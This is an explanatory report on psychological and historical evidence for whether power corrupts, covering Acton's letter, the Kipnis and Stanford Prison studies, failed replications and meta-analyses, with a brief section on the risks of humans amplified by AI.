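# Does power corrupt? Psychological and historical evidence, and what it implies for people amplified by AI

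## What "power corrupts" means and how it can be tested

"Power corrupts" is the claim that holding power over other people makes a person behave worse. Philosophers have argued about it since Plato, and psychologists began to test it in the laboratory in the early 1970s. The familiar wording comes from a private letter that the English historian Lord Acton sent on 5 April 1887 to Mandell Creighton, a Church of England clergyman who was writing a history of the papacy.

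The quarrel between Acton and Creighton began with a book review, according to *Acton, Creighton, and Lea* (Fish, 1947). Creighton had just published two volumes on the popes of 1464 to 1518, the age of the Borgias. In the preface he declined to moralise at every turn, or to look down on anyone who had played a prominent part in European affairs. Acton, a Catholic and a liberal, wrote a hostile review for the *English Historical Review*. Creighton edited the journal, so he had to decide whether to print it. Acton softened the review before it appeared, but the two continued to argue by letter.

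In the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, Acton and Creighton argued over whether historians should hold popes and kings to the same moral standard as everyone else. Creighton thought that a man in high office deserves some allowance because he acts for an institution. Acton rejected any allowance. He wrote that if historians presume anything about holders of power, they should presume guilt, and more strongly as the power grows, because the law seldom reaches such people while they live. He followed this with his well-known sentence, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

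People who quote Acton often drop the words "tends to". *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017), a review of the psychological research, also leaves them out. With those words, Acton's sentence is about averages, so a single ruler can neither prove nor refute it. The second half adds that more power corrupts more. Both halves can be tested, but Acton did not test them. He listed famous offenders, who are not a representative sample of rulers. They included Elizabeth I, who he had heard asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots. Acton was in any case proposing a rule for historians, similar to the suspicion of rulers on which Montesquieu and James Madison had based their theories of government in the eighteenth century.

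Acton's letter also gives two causes without separating them, that bad people become great and that power makes people bad. He wrote that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have influence and no authority, and that authority corrupts them further. Creighton gave a third explanation in his reply of 9 April. He agreed that men in power nearly always have lower morals than the mass of men, but he saw them as "men like myself, sorely tempted by the possession of power". The later historian Herbert Butterfield, in an essay available in the online library Eliohs, noticed that, awkwardly for Acton, his maxim could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn him, because a ruler corrupted by his office is partly its victim.

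### Power, ability and corruption

Weber defined power as the probability that a person can carry out his will despite resistance. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2015) reviews more than twenty later definitions and then defines power over others as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will on them asymmetrically. Discretion is room to choose. The means may be pay, punishment, expertise or charm. Power is asymmetric when the people subject to it cannot do the same in return. Many psychologists define power as control over resources that others value, but Sturm and Antonakis consider this too narrow. Where only men may vote, for instance, men have power over women without handing out or withholding anything.

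Researchers distinguish "power to", the ability to do things, from "power over" other people. A woman who reads six languages can do things that her neighbours cannot, but she imposes nothing on them. The distinction may matter for conduct. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), an experimental paper, found suggestive evidence that power over others increased self-interested behaviour by weakening principled moral reasoning, while power to act did not work this way. Ability can become power over others when they depend on it. If the woman is the only person in a village who can read the landlord's contracts, she can demand something from her neighbours in return for reading them.

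Corruption is harder to define. It is usually defined as the abuse of power by a public official for private gain, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* gives cases that this definition misses. A boxer who takes money to lose a fight holds no public office. A police officer who fabricates evidence against a man he believes guilty gains nothing for himself. Corruption can also occur without bribery, as when an official gives his nephew a job and expects nothing back. It can even be legal, as it was until 1977 for American companies that paid bribes to win foreign contracts. And some terrible wrongs, such as genocide, are not corruption.

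To measure corruption in experiments, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, counted leaders as corrupt to the extent that they used power for personal gain, or broke social norms to benefit themselves at the expense of the common good. They used norms that participants themselves endorsed, so that the researchers' own morals did not set the standard. Following them, this report defines corruption as using power for private gain, or against norms that the power holder would endorse, at the expense of the people subject to it. A ruler who decides badly out of overconfidence or ignorance is not corrupt by this definition, though power may encourage both failings and the harm can be just as great.

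### Four explanations for one dishonest mayor

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the mayor of a mid-sized town gave a $2 million road contract to her brother's firm, which was not the lowest bidder. At least four different histories could have led to this report, but readers conclude that power corrupts.

Perhaps the mayor had been a scrupulous treasurer of the local sports club for ten years, but after three years of people deferring to her at the town hall, she began to feel that she had earned something in return and that procurement rules were for less important people. According to this "change" explanation, having power altered how she thinks, feels or judges.

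Another explanation is selection, meaning that power holders behave worse because people inclined to behave badly seek and obtain power more often. A corrupt mayor, for example, may have padded her expenses in every job she ever held and run for office because mayors sign contracts, in which case office didn't change her. Plato was worried about selection when he wanted to keep the easily tempted out of office.

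She may also be an average resident, whose neighbours would mostly favour a brother too if they had a large contract to award and nobody checking. This is the opportunity explanation, and it fits Creighton's sorely tempted popes well.

The remaining possibility is that mayors do wrong no more often than anyone else. A plumber might hire his cousin over a better applicant, and a café owner might leave cash sales off her tax return, without any reporter covering it. The mayor's favour is bigger because her budget is bigger, and it comes out because the council publishes its minutes. Guinote makes a similar point when she writes that powerful people express themselves more, so others notice their ordinary self-serving biases more easily. Power could also make wrongdoing harder to detect, since a powerful person may be better placed to hide the records.

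A small model from Bendahan and colleagues helps to keep these apart. A leader chooses an amount *x* to take, up to some maximum, and gains *l* for every unit. Society accepts taking up to a level *n*. Every unit beyond *n* costs the leader some discomfort, *c(p)*, which depends on how much power *p* the leader has. If *L* is what the leader started with, the leader's satisfaction is

U(x) = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0)

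A leader feels no guilt about taking up to *n*. Beyond that, the leader takes more only if the gain *l* is larger than the discomfort *c(p)*. Bendahan and colleagues assume that *c* falls as power rises, which is the change explanation. On the selection explanation, *c* already differs between people, and those with a low *c* end up in office. On the opportunity explanation, *c* stays the same, but office raises the maximum or the gain per unit. The formula does not cover the idea that the powerful are merely more visible, because that idea concerns which thefts come to light and how large they look.

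All four can be true of the same town. Power may also affect people differently. Sturm and Antonakis cite experiments by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh in which power made people who cared mainly about others' needs more altruistic, and made people who kept track of favours more self-serving. In a mixed group the two effects could cancel out, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that power has no effect.

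The town needs to know which explanation is true. Screening candidates helps if corrupt people are more likely to gain power, and audits help if power gives people the chance to act on motives they already had. If power changes people, even an excellent candidate may need a short term in office.

### Designs that separate the explanations

Comparing powerful people with powerless ones will not settle whether power corrupts, however large the sample. Sturm and Antonakis make this criticism of much of the research done in real organisations. Firms do not choose managers at random, so a difference between managers and their staff may come from whatever got the managers promoted.

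The cleanest way to rule out selection is to assign power at random. Dishonest people are then about as common among leaders as among everyone else in the experiment, so selection cannot explain a difference between the two groups. Experimenters often combine random assignment with the dictator game, in which one player receives a sum of money and alone decides how much to share with another. The money is real, the players usually stay anonymous, and nobody uses the word "dictator" in front of them. The researcher can vary power by changing how many people depend on the decision or how many options the decider has. Bendahan and colleagues used a variant of this game in which they appointed the leaders themselves, so nobody could seek the post.

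Many psychologists have used an easier method called recalled power, in which participants write about a time when they had power over someone. A comparison group writes about a time without power, or about something mundane, such as what they did yesterday. Sturm and Antonakis object that nobody in such a study receives any power. They also think that participants who have just written about having power can guess what the experimenter is looking for and may act accordingly, while those who wrote about yesterday get no such cue. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Guinote is less worried, and reports that the various ways of creating power in the laboratory generally have similar effects. This is somewhat reassuring, but Sturm and Antonakis had already pointed out that such agreement would not make the recalled-power results genuine. They seem right, since a demand effect can look like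 a real effect of power.

Randomly assigning people to power does not by itself show whether power changes them or just gives them more chances to take. To isolate a change in the person, an experimenter has to give everyone the same choice at the same stakes, away from the setting in which some of them held power. If the leaders still take more, opportunity is a poor explanation. *Does power corrupt the mind?* reports such a result, in which power increased self-interest both in the setting where people held it and outside it. But laboratory power usually lasts about an hour and involves modest sums, so these experiments cannot reproduce something like running a town for three years.

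To study longer spells of power, researchers use natural experiments, such as close elections, in which real events or rules assign people to different conditions almost by chance. Two candidates separated by twenty votes out of forty thousand both wanted the job, and rain on polling day might have reversed the result. Across many such contests, narrow winners and narrow losers should be much alike in ambition and honesty, so a later gap between them comes from holding office. The comparison cannot show whether office changed the winners or only gave them opportunities. It also cannot show whether candidates in general are worse than people who never run, which would require comparing the losers with the public.

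The effect of opportunity is easiest to see when the rules change but the same people stay in office. For example, a state might announce in March that it will audit every town's contracts, and a mayor who overpaid her brother in February might then take the lowest bid in April. Her character can hardly have changed in two months. But something else might have frightened her, such as a scandal in the next county, so a careful researcher also follows similar towns where no audit is planned.

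To correct for visibility, researchers have to record the choices of powerful and powerless people on the same scale, including choices that nobody would have reported, so they can't rely on headlines.

### Replication and effect size

Suppose that in a dictator game with ten dollars at stake, ordinary players keep $6.00 on average and players with extra power keep $6.20, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of $2.00 in each group. The effect size is the difference between the groups, which researchers often divide by the standard deviation to compare studies. Here it is 0.20 / 2.00 = 0.1, which is small. If you picked one player at random from each group, the powerful one would keep more about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if power made no difference. If the powerful players kept $7.00 on average, the effect size would be 0.5, and the powerful one would keep more about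 64 times in 100.

Suppose a researcher runs this study with thirty people in each group. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty. With groups of thirty, the difference has to reach about a dollar to be significant, but the true difference is twenty cents. So the study will probably miss it, and if it does find a significant difference, it will exaggerate the effect about fivefold. Journals tend to publish striking findings, so readers are likely to see the exaggerated result. To detect the twenty-cent difference reliably, the researcher would need around 1,600 people in each group.

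A replication repeats a study with new participants, preferably many more of them, to see whether the result recurs. A single failed replication seldom shows whether the original result was a fluke, the effect is real but much smaller than first reported, or the conditions differed in some way that mattered.

Even a small effect can matter. A slight shift toward selfishness that does little harm in a decision about ten dollars can do great harm when one person decides for a country.

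### Why the answer matters for AI

Some people who fear autonomous AI systems would rather use AI to strengthen human beings, so that a human with human values stays in charge. But greatly strengthened humans may be no safer. An AI-amplified individual is a person who directs AI systems that greatly extend their capacity to know, decide and act. This added ability becomes power only where other people cannot match it or refuse it. The risk depends on why powerful people misbehave. If it is mainly because people prone to misbehave are more likely to gain power, the danger lies in who gets hold of the systems. If it is mainly because power gives people more opportunity to misbehave, safety depends on whether anyone can check what they do. If power changes people, a decent person whom everyone had good reason to trust at the start could become dangerous later.

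## Simulated managers and mock prison guards, 1971 to 1972

In 1972 the American psychologist David Kipnis published "Does Power Corrupt?", one of the first experiments to assign power at random. He asked 28 business students to manage workers they could not see. The workers did not exist, and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance, so every manager saw the same performance. Half of the managers could change workers' pay, transfer them or dismiss them, while the other half could only try to persuade them to do more.

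Managers with power made 198 attempts to influence their workers, about fourteen each, and relied on persuasion in only 32 of them (16 percent). These figures come from *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013), an undergraduate thesis that summarises the experiment and tries to repeat it. On its own, the result is weak evidence that power changes people, because managers without power could use only persuasion.

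The managers' opinions of their workers are better evidence, because both groups answered the same questions about the same output. Managers with power gave workers lower ratings for ability and worth to the company, and were less willing to rehire or promote them. Managers without power were almost three times as likely to attribute a worker's effort to a wish to do well, while those with power more often attributed it to something external, such as pay. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet the worker for a coffee or a Coke, 79 percent of the managers without power said yes, compared with 35 percent of those with power. The two groups did not differ in self-esteem.

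### From using power to devaluing people

Kipnis thought that each of these results led to the next. Someone who can change a worker's pay is tempted to use that power instead of persuading the worker. When the work gets done, the manager concludes that the worker did it for the money. The manager therefore gives the worker little credit, thinks less of the worker and prefers to keep a distance. Similarly, a father who pays his daughter to practise the piano may never find out whether she likes playing, and may come to believe that she is lazy.

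Kipnis found that the more often managers with power tried to influence a worker, the lower they rated that worker's worth, which fits the middle of this chain. But the low opinion could come first, since a manager who already thinks a worker is slow will probably send more instructions. Kipnis assigned power at random but could not assign how often people used it. His experiment therefore supports the claim that having power lowers people's opinion of subordinates, but it does not show whether using that power is the reason.

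Kipnis measured less than the title of his paper suggests. His managers were not corrupt in the sense of this report, because they took nothing for themselves and used powers that he had told them they could use. However, a low opinion of subordinates could make corruption easier. In the model from Bendahan and colleagues, a leader takes more when taking causes less discomfort, and taking from people who seem to deserve little is presumably more comfortable.

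The experiment was also very small, with fourteen managers in each group. The percentages for coffee correspond to about five managers with power and eleven without. If three more managers with power had said yes, the gap would have halved. All the participants were business students, and MacLellan cites a 1973 study in which MBA students scored higher than working managers on a test of Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others. This cannot explain the difference between Kipnis's two groups, since both were business students, but other people might react less strongly to power.

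In 2013 MacLellan could find no published replication of Kipnis's study, and none of nine specialists knew of one. MacLellan's own attempt had seven participants, far too few to test whether managers with power rate workers lower. MacLellan reports that managers hardly ever used their power, and suggests that norms at work have changed since 1972. But MacLellan counted only threats as a use of power. All four managers who could offer a two-dollar raise did so, which looks much like what Kipnis saw.

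Other research gives some support to the finding about ratings. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't*, a later paper on power and antisocial behaviour, cites work by Georgesen and Harris (1998) showing that powerful people tend to undervalue others. Foulk, a management researcher, describes an experiment in which employees reported treating their co-workers more abusively on days when they felt powerful than on days when they didn't. Foulk attributes this to feeling distant from co-workers. But the employees were describing their own behaviour, and they also said that others were ruder to them on those days, so feeling powerful may partly have changed what they noticed.

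### The prison in the Stanford basement

In August 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and two graduate students, Craig Haney and Curtis Banks, built a mock prison in a basement corridor at Stanford University. They wanted to know whether prisons are brutal because of the people in them or the situation. This is hard to tell in real prisons, since cruel people may apply to become guards.

Haney, Banks and Zimbardo tried to remove this difficulty in *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison*. They advertised in a newspaper for men to join a study of "prison life" at $15 a day. Of the 75 who replied, they chose the 24 who seemed most stable and mature and least antisocial, and divided them at random into guards and prisoners. After dropouts and reserves, there were eleven guards and ten prisoners. The two groups did not differ significantly on any personality test. Selection therefore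 can't explain why guards treated prisoners worse than prisoners treated guards, although men who answer an advertisement about prison life may not be typical.

Local police "arrested" the prisoners at home. At the prison, the staff stripped them and gave them smocks to wear without underwear, a chain for one ankle, and a number to replace their names. The guards wore khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses and carried wooden batons. They worked eight-hour shifts in groups of three, then went home. Zimbardo acted as superintendent and an undergraduate, David Jaffe, as warden. According to the paper, the researchers told the guards to keep reasonable order, forbade physical violence, and otherwise gave them "only minimal guidelines".

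The guards soon went well beyond keeping order. They stretched roll calls from ten minutes to as long as several hours. They cancelled films and reading time, and treated sleeping, eating and using the toilet as privileges that prisoners had to earn. They also locked prisoners in an unlit closet two feet wide and two feet deep. One guard later said, "Power can be a great pleasure." In the incidents the researchers filmed, guards made 61 of the 67 insults and 27 of the 32 threats.

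By the second day, a prisoner showed signs of severe distress. The researchers released five prisoners early, four of them for crying, rage, depression or acute anxiety and one for a stress-related rash. They had planned a two-week study but stopped it after six days because the reactions were so intense. The remaining prisoners were delighted, while most of the guards seemed sorry to give up their power. Several times, guards had stayed on after their shifts without extra pay.

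Haney and colleagues concluded that the prison situation had made normal young men cruel. By the end, they wrote, guards were aggressive simply as a "natural" consequence of wearing the uniform and asserting the power of the role. They compared their work with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger. They thought their study went a step further because their guards had no authority figure standing over them.

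Even without later revelations, this conclusion was too strong. The researchers judged that at least a third of the guards, about four men, had become far more aggressive than one would expect. Other guards were strict but fair, and a few hardly used their power at all. The evening shift gave more than twice as many commands as the others, although every shift had the same authority. The most hostile man on each shift tended to take the lead while the rest followed or kept quiet, so the eleven guards were not independent cases. The researchers also filmed only about twelve hours and tended to choose dramatic moments.

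The experiment also had no comparison group of guards with the same power but a different briefing or different uniforms. Without one, nobody can separate the effect of having power from the effect of what the staff told the guards to do with it.

### Recordings of the staff coaching guards

Nearly fifty years later, Le Texier (2019) searched the Stanford archives and interviewed 15 participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*. He found that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat prisoners, and that Zimbardo had borrowed much of the design from a mock prison that Jaffe and other students had run three months before the experiment. A footnote in the original paper hints at this by thanking the warden for having "pre-tested some of the variables".

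In one especially damaging recording, an 18-minute conversation, Jaffe presses a reluctant guard named John Mark to be tougher and take a more active part, explaining that the results could help reform real prisons. In-Mind's *Doing ill for 'the greater good'* describes the recording as perhaps the most revealing item in the archive. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty* (2019), treat the conversation as an example of leadership. In their view, people become cruel when leaders persuade them that harsh acts serve a worthy cause they share, and are unlikely to become cruel merely because someone gives them a role.

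The guards had also heard a briefing from Zimbardo before the prisoners arrived. Almost fifty years later, the psychologist Jared Bartels showed its script to new participants. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* reports that these participants thought Zimbardo expected guards to be hostile and oppressive, which points to a demand effect. Bartels measured expectations, not behaviour, so he could not show how much of the guards' cruelty came from the briefing. But the superintendent and the warden were both telling the guards what the project needed, so the original paper's claim that the guards acted without an authority figure is hard to accept.

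Zimbardo (2018), in *Philip Zimbardo's Response to Recent Criticisms of the Stanford Prison Experiment*, maintained that none of the criticism offered substantial evidence against his main conclusion. The original paper gives him some support, since it reported that guards often harassed prisoners more when they were alone with them and out of range of the recording equipment. One guard kept a prisoner in the closet all night, longer than the guards' own rules allowed, and tried to hide it from the staff because he thought they were too soft. Someone who only wants to please the experimenter has little reason to do that. Coaching may therefore explain how the harshness began better than how far some guards took it. But nobody knows whether those guards would have gone so far if the staff had asked for restraint.

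### Guards who did not become tyrants

Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam, psychologists working in Britain, ran their own mock prison in 2001, which the BBC filmed and broadcast the following year. It went very differently (Reicher and Haslam, 2006). They randomly assigned five men to be guards and ten to be prisoners, and did not coach the guards to be harsh. The guards were uneasy about their authority and could not agree on how to use it. The prisoners grew more united, and on the sixth day some of them broke out of their cells and ended the guards' control.

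Guards and prisoners then agreed to run the place together as equals. This arrangement soon began to fail as well, and a few men, including former prisoners, planned to take over as new, much stricter guards. The researchers stopped the study after eight days. The men who had received power by chance were reluctant to use it, while those who later wanted to be harsh had to seek it. With so few people this is only suggestive, but it fits the selection explanation better than the idea that power changes whoever gets it.

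In a commentary published alongside the 2006 paper, Zimbardo called the work a "scientifically irresponsible 'made-for-TV study'", as Times Higher Education's *Re-engaging with the Stanford Prison Experiment* recounts. His objection to the television cameras was reasonable. The BBC guards knew that the public would watch and judge them, whereas Zimbardo had hidden his cameras and his guards mostly thought he was studying the prisoners. The BBC guards may therefore have been mild because they were accountable. They may also have heard of the Stanford guards and not wanted to resemble them. The two teams later reconciled, and in 2018 they published a joint statement of what they agreed on, Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues' *Dealing with toxic behaviour*.

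The two prisons differed in too many ways for anyone to say that coaching made the difference. But if a guard's role were enough to make people tyrants, the BBC guards should have become tyrants too. The Stanford study is better evidence of what people will do when someone in charge asks them to be harsh and gives them a good reason. Milgram's work is similar, and *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) also explains it by people's identification with an authority that presents vicious acts as virtuous. In the Stanford study, some ordinary students complied readily and added cruelties of their own, while others, like Mark, held back.

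Zimbardo himself had the most power in the Stanford basement. He could have ended the experiment at any time, but he let it run for four more days after the first prisoner began to break down. In their paper, he and his co-authors admit that the experimenters became personally involved and "were not as distant and objective" as they should have been. Zimbardo was not randomly assigned to be superintendent, and there was no other superintendent to compare him with.

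## Does power dull perspective-taking? The letter E experiment and its replications

The studies of 1971 and 1972 recorded how people with power treated others, but gave little evidence about how power had affected their thinking. In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed an answer, the approach-inhibition theory of power. It quickly became the dominant theory in the field, according to *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a large review led by the management researcher Tyler Sabey.

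According to the theory, people with power pay more attention to rewards, feel good more often, rely on quick, automatic judgements and act with less restraint. People without power depend on others for what they need, so they watch for threats, feel worse, think more carefully and hold back.

The theory implies that power should weaken empathy. A tenant who is behind on the rent has more reason to study the landlord's face than the landlord has to study the tenant's. The theory also implies that power should make people take more risks, because they think more about possible gains than possible losses.

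This is a version of the change explanation. In Bendahan and colleagues' model, it would help explain why the discomfort of taking too much, *c(p)*, falls as power rises. But people who restrain themselves less do not necessarily behave worse. They may also speak up against a bad plan, or help a stranger while everyone else hesitates.

Some early experiments in this line of work tested action rather than morality. In *From Power to Action*, Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) gave some participants power in a group task, then had everyone play a simulated game of blackjack. Those with power were more likely to take another card, which can improve a hand or lose the game. Another experiment introduced the recalled-power method. Participants wrote about a time when they had or lacked power, then sat in a room with a fan blowing at them. Those who had written about having power were more likely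 to do something about the fan.

In a later experiment on risk, 100 Americans recalled either having or lacking power, then rated how acceptable it would be to break the speed limit when late for an appointment (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017, *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*). Those who recalled having power rated speeding about 0.3 points more acceptable on a 7-point scale, a difference that chance could easily produce.

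### Drawing an E for someone else to read

In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) tested whether power makes people less likely to take other people's points of view. The 57 participants first wrote about a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them. Each participant then drew a capital E on their own forehead with a marker pen.

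If you draw the E with its arms pointing to your own right, it looks backwards to anyone facing you, so you have to reverse it to make it readable for them. Galinsky and colleagues took an E that looks backwards to others as a sign that the person drawing it had not spontaneously considered how things look to someone else. Of the participants who had recalled having power, 33 percent drew the E this way, compared with 12 percent of those who had recalled lacking it.

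The percentage difference is large, but with fewer than thirty participants in a typical group, it amounts to only five or six people. Most people in both groups drew the E so that the onlooker could read it.

Other experiments in the paper had similar results. In two of them, participants who had recalled having power were more likely to overlook that other people lacked information they themselves had. In another, they were less accurate than a comparison group at judging emotions from people's expressions.

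Even if the result is real, the E task measures something different from corruption. It shows whose viewpoint a person takes spontaneously, but not whether they could take another viewpoint if it mattered, or would care about what they saw from it. Being good at taking other viewpoints also doesn't prevent bad conduct, since a swindler has to be good at imagining what the victim believes. Ignoring other viewpoints could still lead to bad conduct indirectly, through carelessness rather than greed, because someone who does not notice that a decision hurts others has less reason to stop.

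### The replications

Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead task in person and ran versions of it online with American and British participants. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. Across all samples, the odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95 percent interval from 0.55 to 1.33.

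An odds ratio is the odds of something in one group divided by the odds in another. In the original experiment, for every powerful participant who drew the E for themselves, about two drew it for others, so the odds were about one to two. Among the powerless, they were roughly one to seven. The odds ratio is about 3.6. If power made no difference, it would be 1.

The interval shows which true ratios fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the whole study many times and calculated a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true ratio. If 12 percent of powerless people draw the E for themselves, as in the original, a ratio of 0.55 would mean that about 7 percent of powerful people do so, and a ratio of 1.33 would mean about 15 percent. The replications are therefore consistent with a small effect in either direction, or none, but not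 with anything like 33 percent. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk do not state in their abstract which group's odds they divided by which, but with the groups swapped, the interval would run from about 0.75 to 1.82, which still includes 1 and falls far short of 3.6.

The original experiment was too small to give a precise estimate. Its percentages imply an interval from roughly 1 to 14, so the two sets of results overlap a little. The most natural explanation for both is that the true effect is small or zero and the first study greatly overestimated it.

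*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) reported a much larger test. Research teams at 20 American and Canadian institutions tested the same ten effects, recruiting 2,696 students and another 737 people online. One of the effects came from the 2006 paper on power and perspective-taking, but participants did the power study on a computer, so it did not use the forehead task.

The organisers had asked the original researchers for materials and advice, and thank Galinsky and one of his co-authors, Ena Inesi. FORRT's entry on *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* in an online atlas of replications lists the replication as failed and quotes the verdict that there was no evidence of an effect. With roughly 1,700 people in each group, the project had a good chance of detecting even an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation.

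Many Labs 3 may have been a weak test of the original finding, because participants did up to ten tasks in half an hour and the other tasks might have weakened a brief feeling of power. But the computer tasks came in random order, so some participants did the power study early. And if a few short tasks can erase the effect, it would be a poor explanation of how people behave after years in office.

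### Did participants find power hard to remember?

Galinsky also worked with Lammers on a possible explanation for why replications of recalled power fail. In their view, the effect depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. Someone who quickly thinks of a time when they had power may conclude that they are fairly powerful, while someone who struggles to find an example may conclude the opposite, even though both end up writing about having power.

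The idea comes from a 1991 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, who asked people to list either six or twelve examples of their own assertiveness. People who listed twelve rated themselves as less assertive than people who listed six, apparently because the last few examples were hard to think of.

In three of four experiments by Lammers and colleagues, participants recalled having or lacking power and later rated how easy this had been. Among people who had found it especially easy, those who recalled having power were more confident, more defiant towards a landlord who wanted them to move out, and more tolerant of speeding than those who recalled lacking it. These differences disappeared among people who had found recall relatively hard. The gap for speeding was 1.3 points when recall was easy and reversed, though not reliably, when recall was hard.

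The fourth experiment is better evidence, because the researchers varied how hard the task was. They asked 202 people to recall either two or eight examples of having power, or of lacking it. With two examples, people who recalled having power rated their confidence at 5.3 out of 7, and people who recalled lacking it at 4.1. With eight examples, the two groups were almost equally confident, at 4.8 and 4.6.

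This makes it plausible that ease of recall affects confidence, but it is not a good reason to discount the failed replications of the E experiment. None of the four experiments measured perspective-taking. In the three where people recalled a single event, average ease was above 5 out of 7, so most people seem to find the task fairly easy. Yet in two of those three, recalling power had no significant effect overall. Difficulty could explain the failed replications only if participants in those studies had unusual trouble remembering a time when they had power, and nobody has shown that they did.

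Lammers and colleagues suggest that students may find it hard to recall power during finals week, when professors are deciding their grades. If so, results should differ at the end of the semester. Many Labs 3 was designed mainly to test whether results change over the semester, and Ebersole and colleagues found little evidence that they do. Also, if difficulty only weakens the effect for some people, without reversing it, the average across more than three thousand people should still be positive.

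A similar dispute arose over "power posing". In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that 42 people who briefly held expansive or cramped postures differed afterwards in their hormone levels and willingness to gamble. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues tried this with 200 people in 2015, those who held expansive postures said they felt more powerful, but the postures didn't change their hormone levels or risk-taking. Lammers and colleagues note that Ranehill's participants held the pose for three minutes instead of one, which may have felt awkward. But Carney wrote in 2016 that she no longer believed the effects were real.

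### What the recall task measures

Studies that ask people to recall having power may not measure the effects of power, even if their results replicate perfectly. Participants don't gain control over anyone, as Sturm and Antonakis objected, and it is not clear that they even feel that they have.

Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, ran into this problem while testing a claim that feeling powerful improves people's golf. In their first experiment, 73 students wrote about either a time they had power over someone or an interaction they'd had the day before. Independent readers rated how much power the essays described on an eight-point scale, and the first group's essays averaged 5.4, against 1.3 for the second's. But when the students rated how much in charge they had felt in those situations, the two groups hardly differed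 (3.5 and 3.3 out of 5). Students who described an ordinary interaction, such as lunch with a friend, may also have felt in charge of it.

The gap in the writers' own ratings was larger in a second experiment, so the task sometimes works better. The effect on performance was small either way. Across several experiments on golf and other motor skills, with 603 people in all, it was 0.09 standard deviations, compared with about 0.7 in the original study. The changes in performance were also unrelated to how powerful people had felt.

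Giving people actual roles might produce stronger results. *When those who know do share* (Scholl, Landkammer and Sassenberg, 2019) tested whether power makes people keep useful information to themselves. In the first experiment, participants learned that they would be either a manager or a worker in a team building a puzzle. The manager's evaluation of the workers would decide how many lottery tickets each person got. While they waited, everyone did a seemingly unrelated study, a riddle about a monk's buried treasure that people could solve only by sharing clues.

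The first three experiments had between 123 and 185 participants each and largely supported the prediction that powerful people share less. Scholl and colleagues then ran two larger, preregistered experiments, with 323 and 547 participants. Together, the five experiments gave weak to no evidence that power reduces sharing. If the researchers had published after the first three, their work would have looked like another demonstration that power makes people selfish.

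The unrelated riddle was a precaution against demand effects. The forehead task also helps guard against them, because it makes the researcher's aim hard to guess.

Lammers and colleagues argue that demand effects cannot fully explain the findings. In their fourth experiment, people who had to give eight examples of power should have been the most likely to guess that the study was about power, yet they showed the weakest effect. This argument is reasonable, but participants who guess a study's aim may not want to cooperate with it. Those who had to give eight examples spent more than twice as long on the task and found it harder and more irritating, and their annoyance may have made them less inclined to give the researcher the expected answer.

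A simpler flaw is that the E experiment had no control group. It compared people who had recalled having power, 33 percent of whom drew the E for themselves, with people who had recalled lacking it, 12 percent of whom did. If 33 percent of people would draw it that way without recalling either experience, then recalling power changed nothing, and recalling powerlessness made people more attentive to others. If the ordinary figure is 12 percent, recalling power caused the whole difference. The experiment didn't measure that figure, and power dulls perspective-taking only if it is below 33 percent.

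This matters because most people who gain power were not particularly powerless before. If the effect comes from powerlessness, promoting an ordinary employee might barely change how she sees others, while demoting or frightening her might make her watch them more closely.

Studies with a control group have mixed results. In the first experiment by Lammers and colleagues, the control group's confidence was roughly midway between that of the powerful and powerless groups, which suggests that power and powerlessness both had some effect. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* tested 295 people, compared with 113 in the original, and distinguished power over others from freedom from other people's influence. People with power over others stereotyped less than people with freedom from influence, but neither group differed significantly from the controls. The original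 also found that both kinds of power made people more ready to act, but the replication did not.

### Four meta-analyses that seem to disagree

Sabey's review is the largest of the four meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. It covers 1,712 effects from 813 samples and 269,534 participants, and it found good support for the approach-inhibition theory. Power was associated with more attention to rewards, more positive feeling and less inhibited behaviour, and its links with approach were stronger than those with inhibition. Feelings accounted for more of the connection between power and behaviour than thoughts did.

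Much of what the theory predicts is not about empathy or morals, so it is less of an answer to the failed replications than it first appears. *Why power makes people bolder*, an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Sabey's university, reports that power was associated with helping others and speaking up, and also with aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. Sabey compares power to caffeine because he thinks it heightens whatever is already there. This resembles the finding by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh that power made caring people more altruistic and score-keeping people more self-serving. But an average link with both helping and aggression does not show that power made kind people help and hostile people attack. Showing that requires knowing what the people were like beforehand.

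*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 effects from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, in which researchers temporarily made people feel powerful or powerless and then measured their helping, giving or cooperation. It found no significant overall effect. The average effect was −0.03 standard deviations in studies that used recalled power and similar methods, and −0.10 in studies that assigned people roles, both well within what chance could produce.

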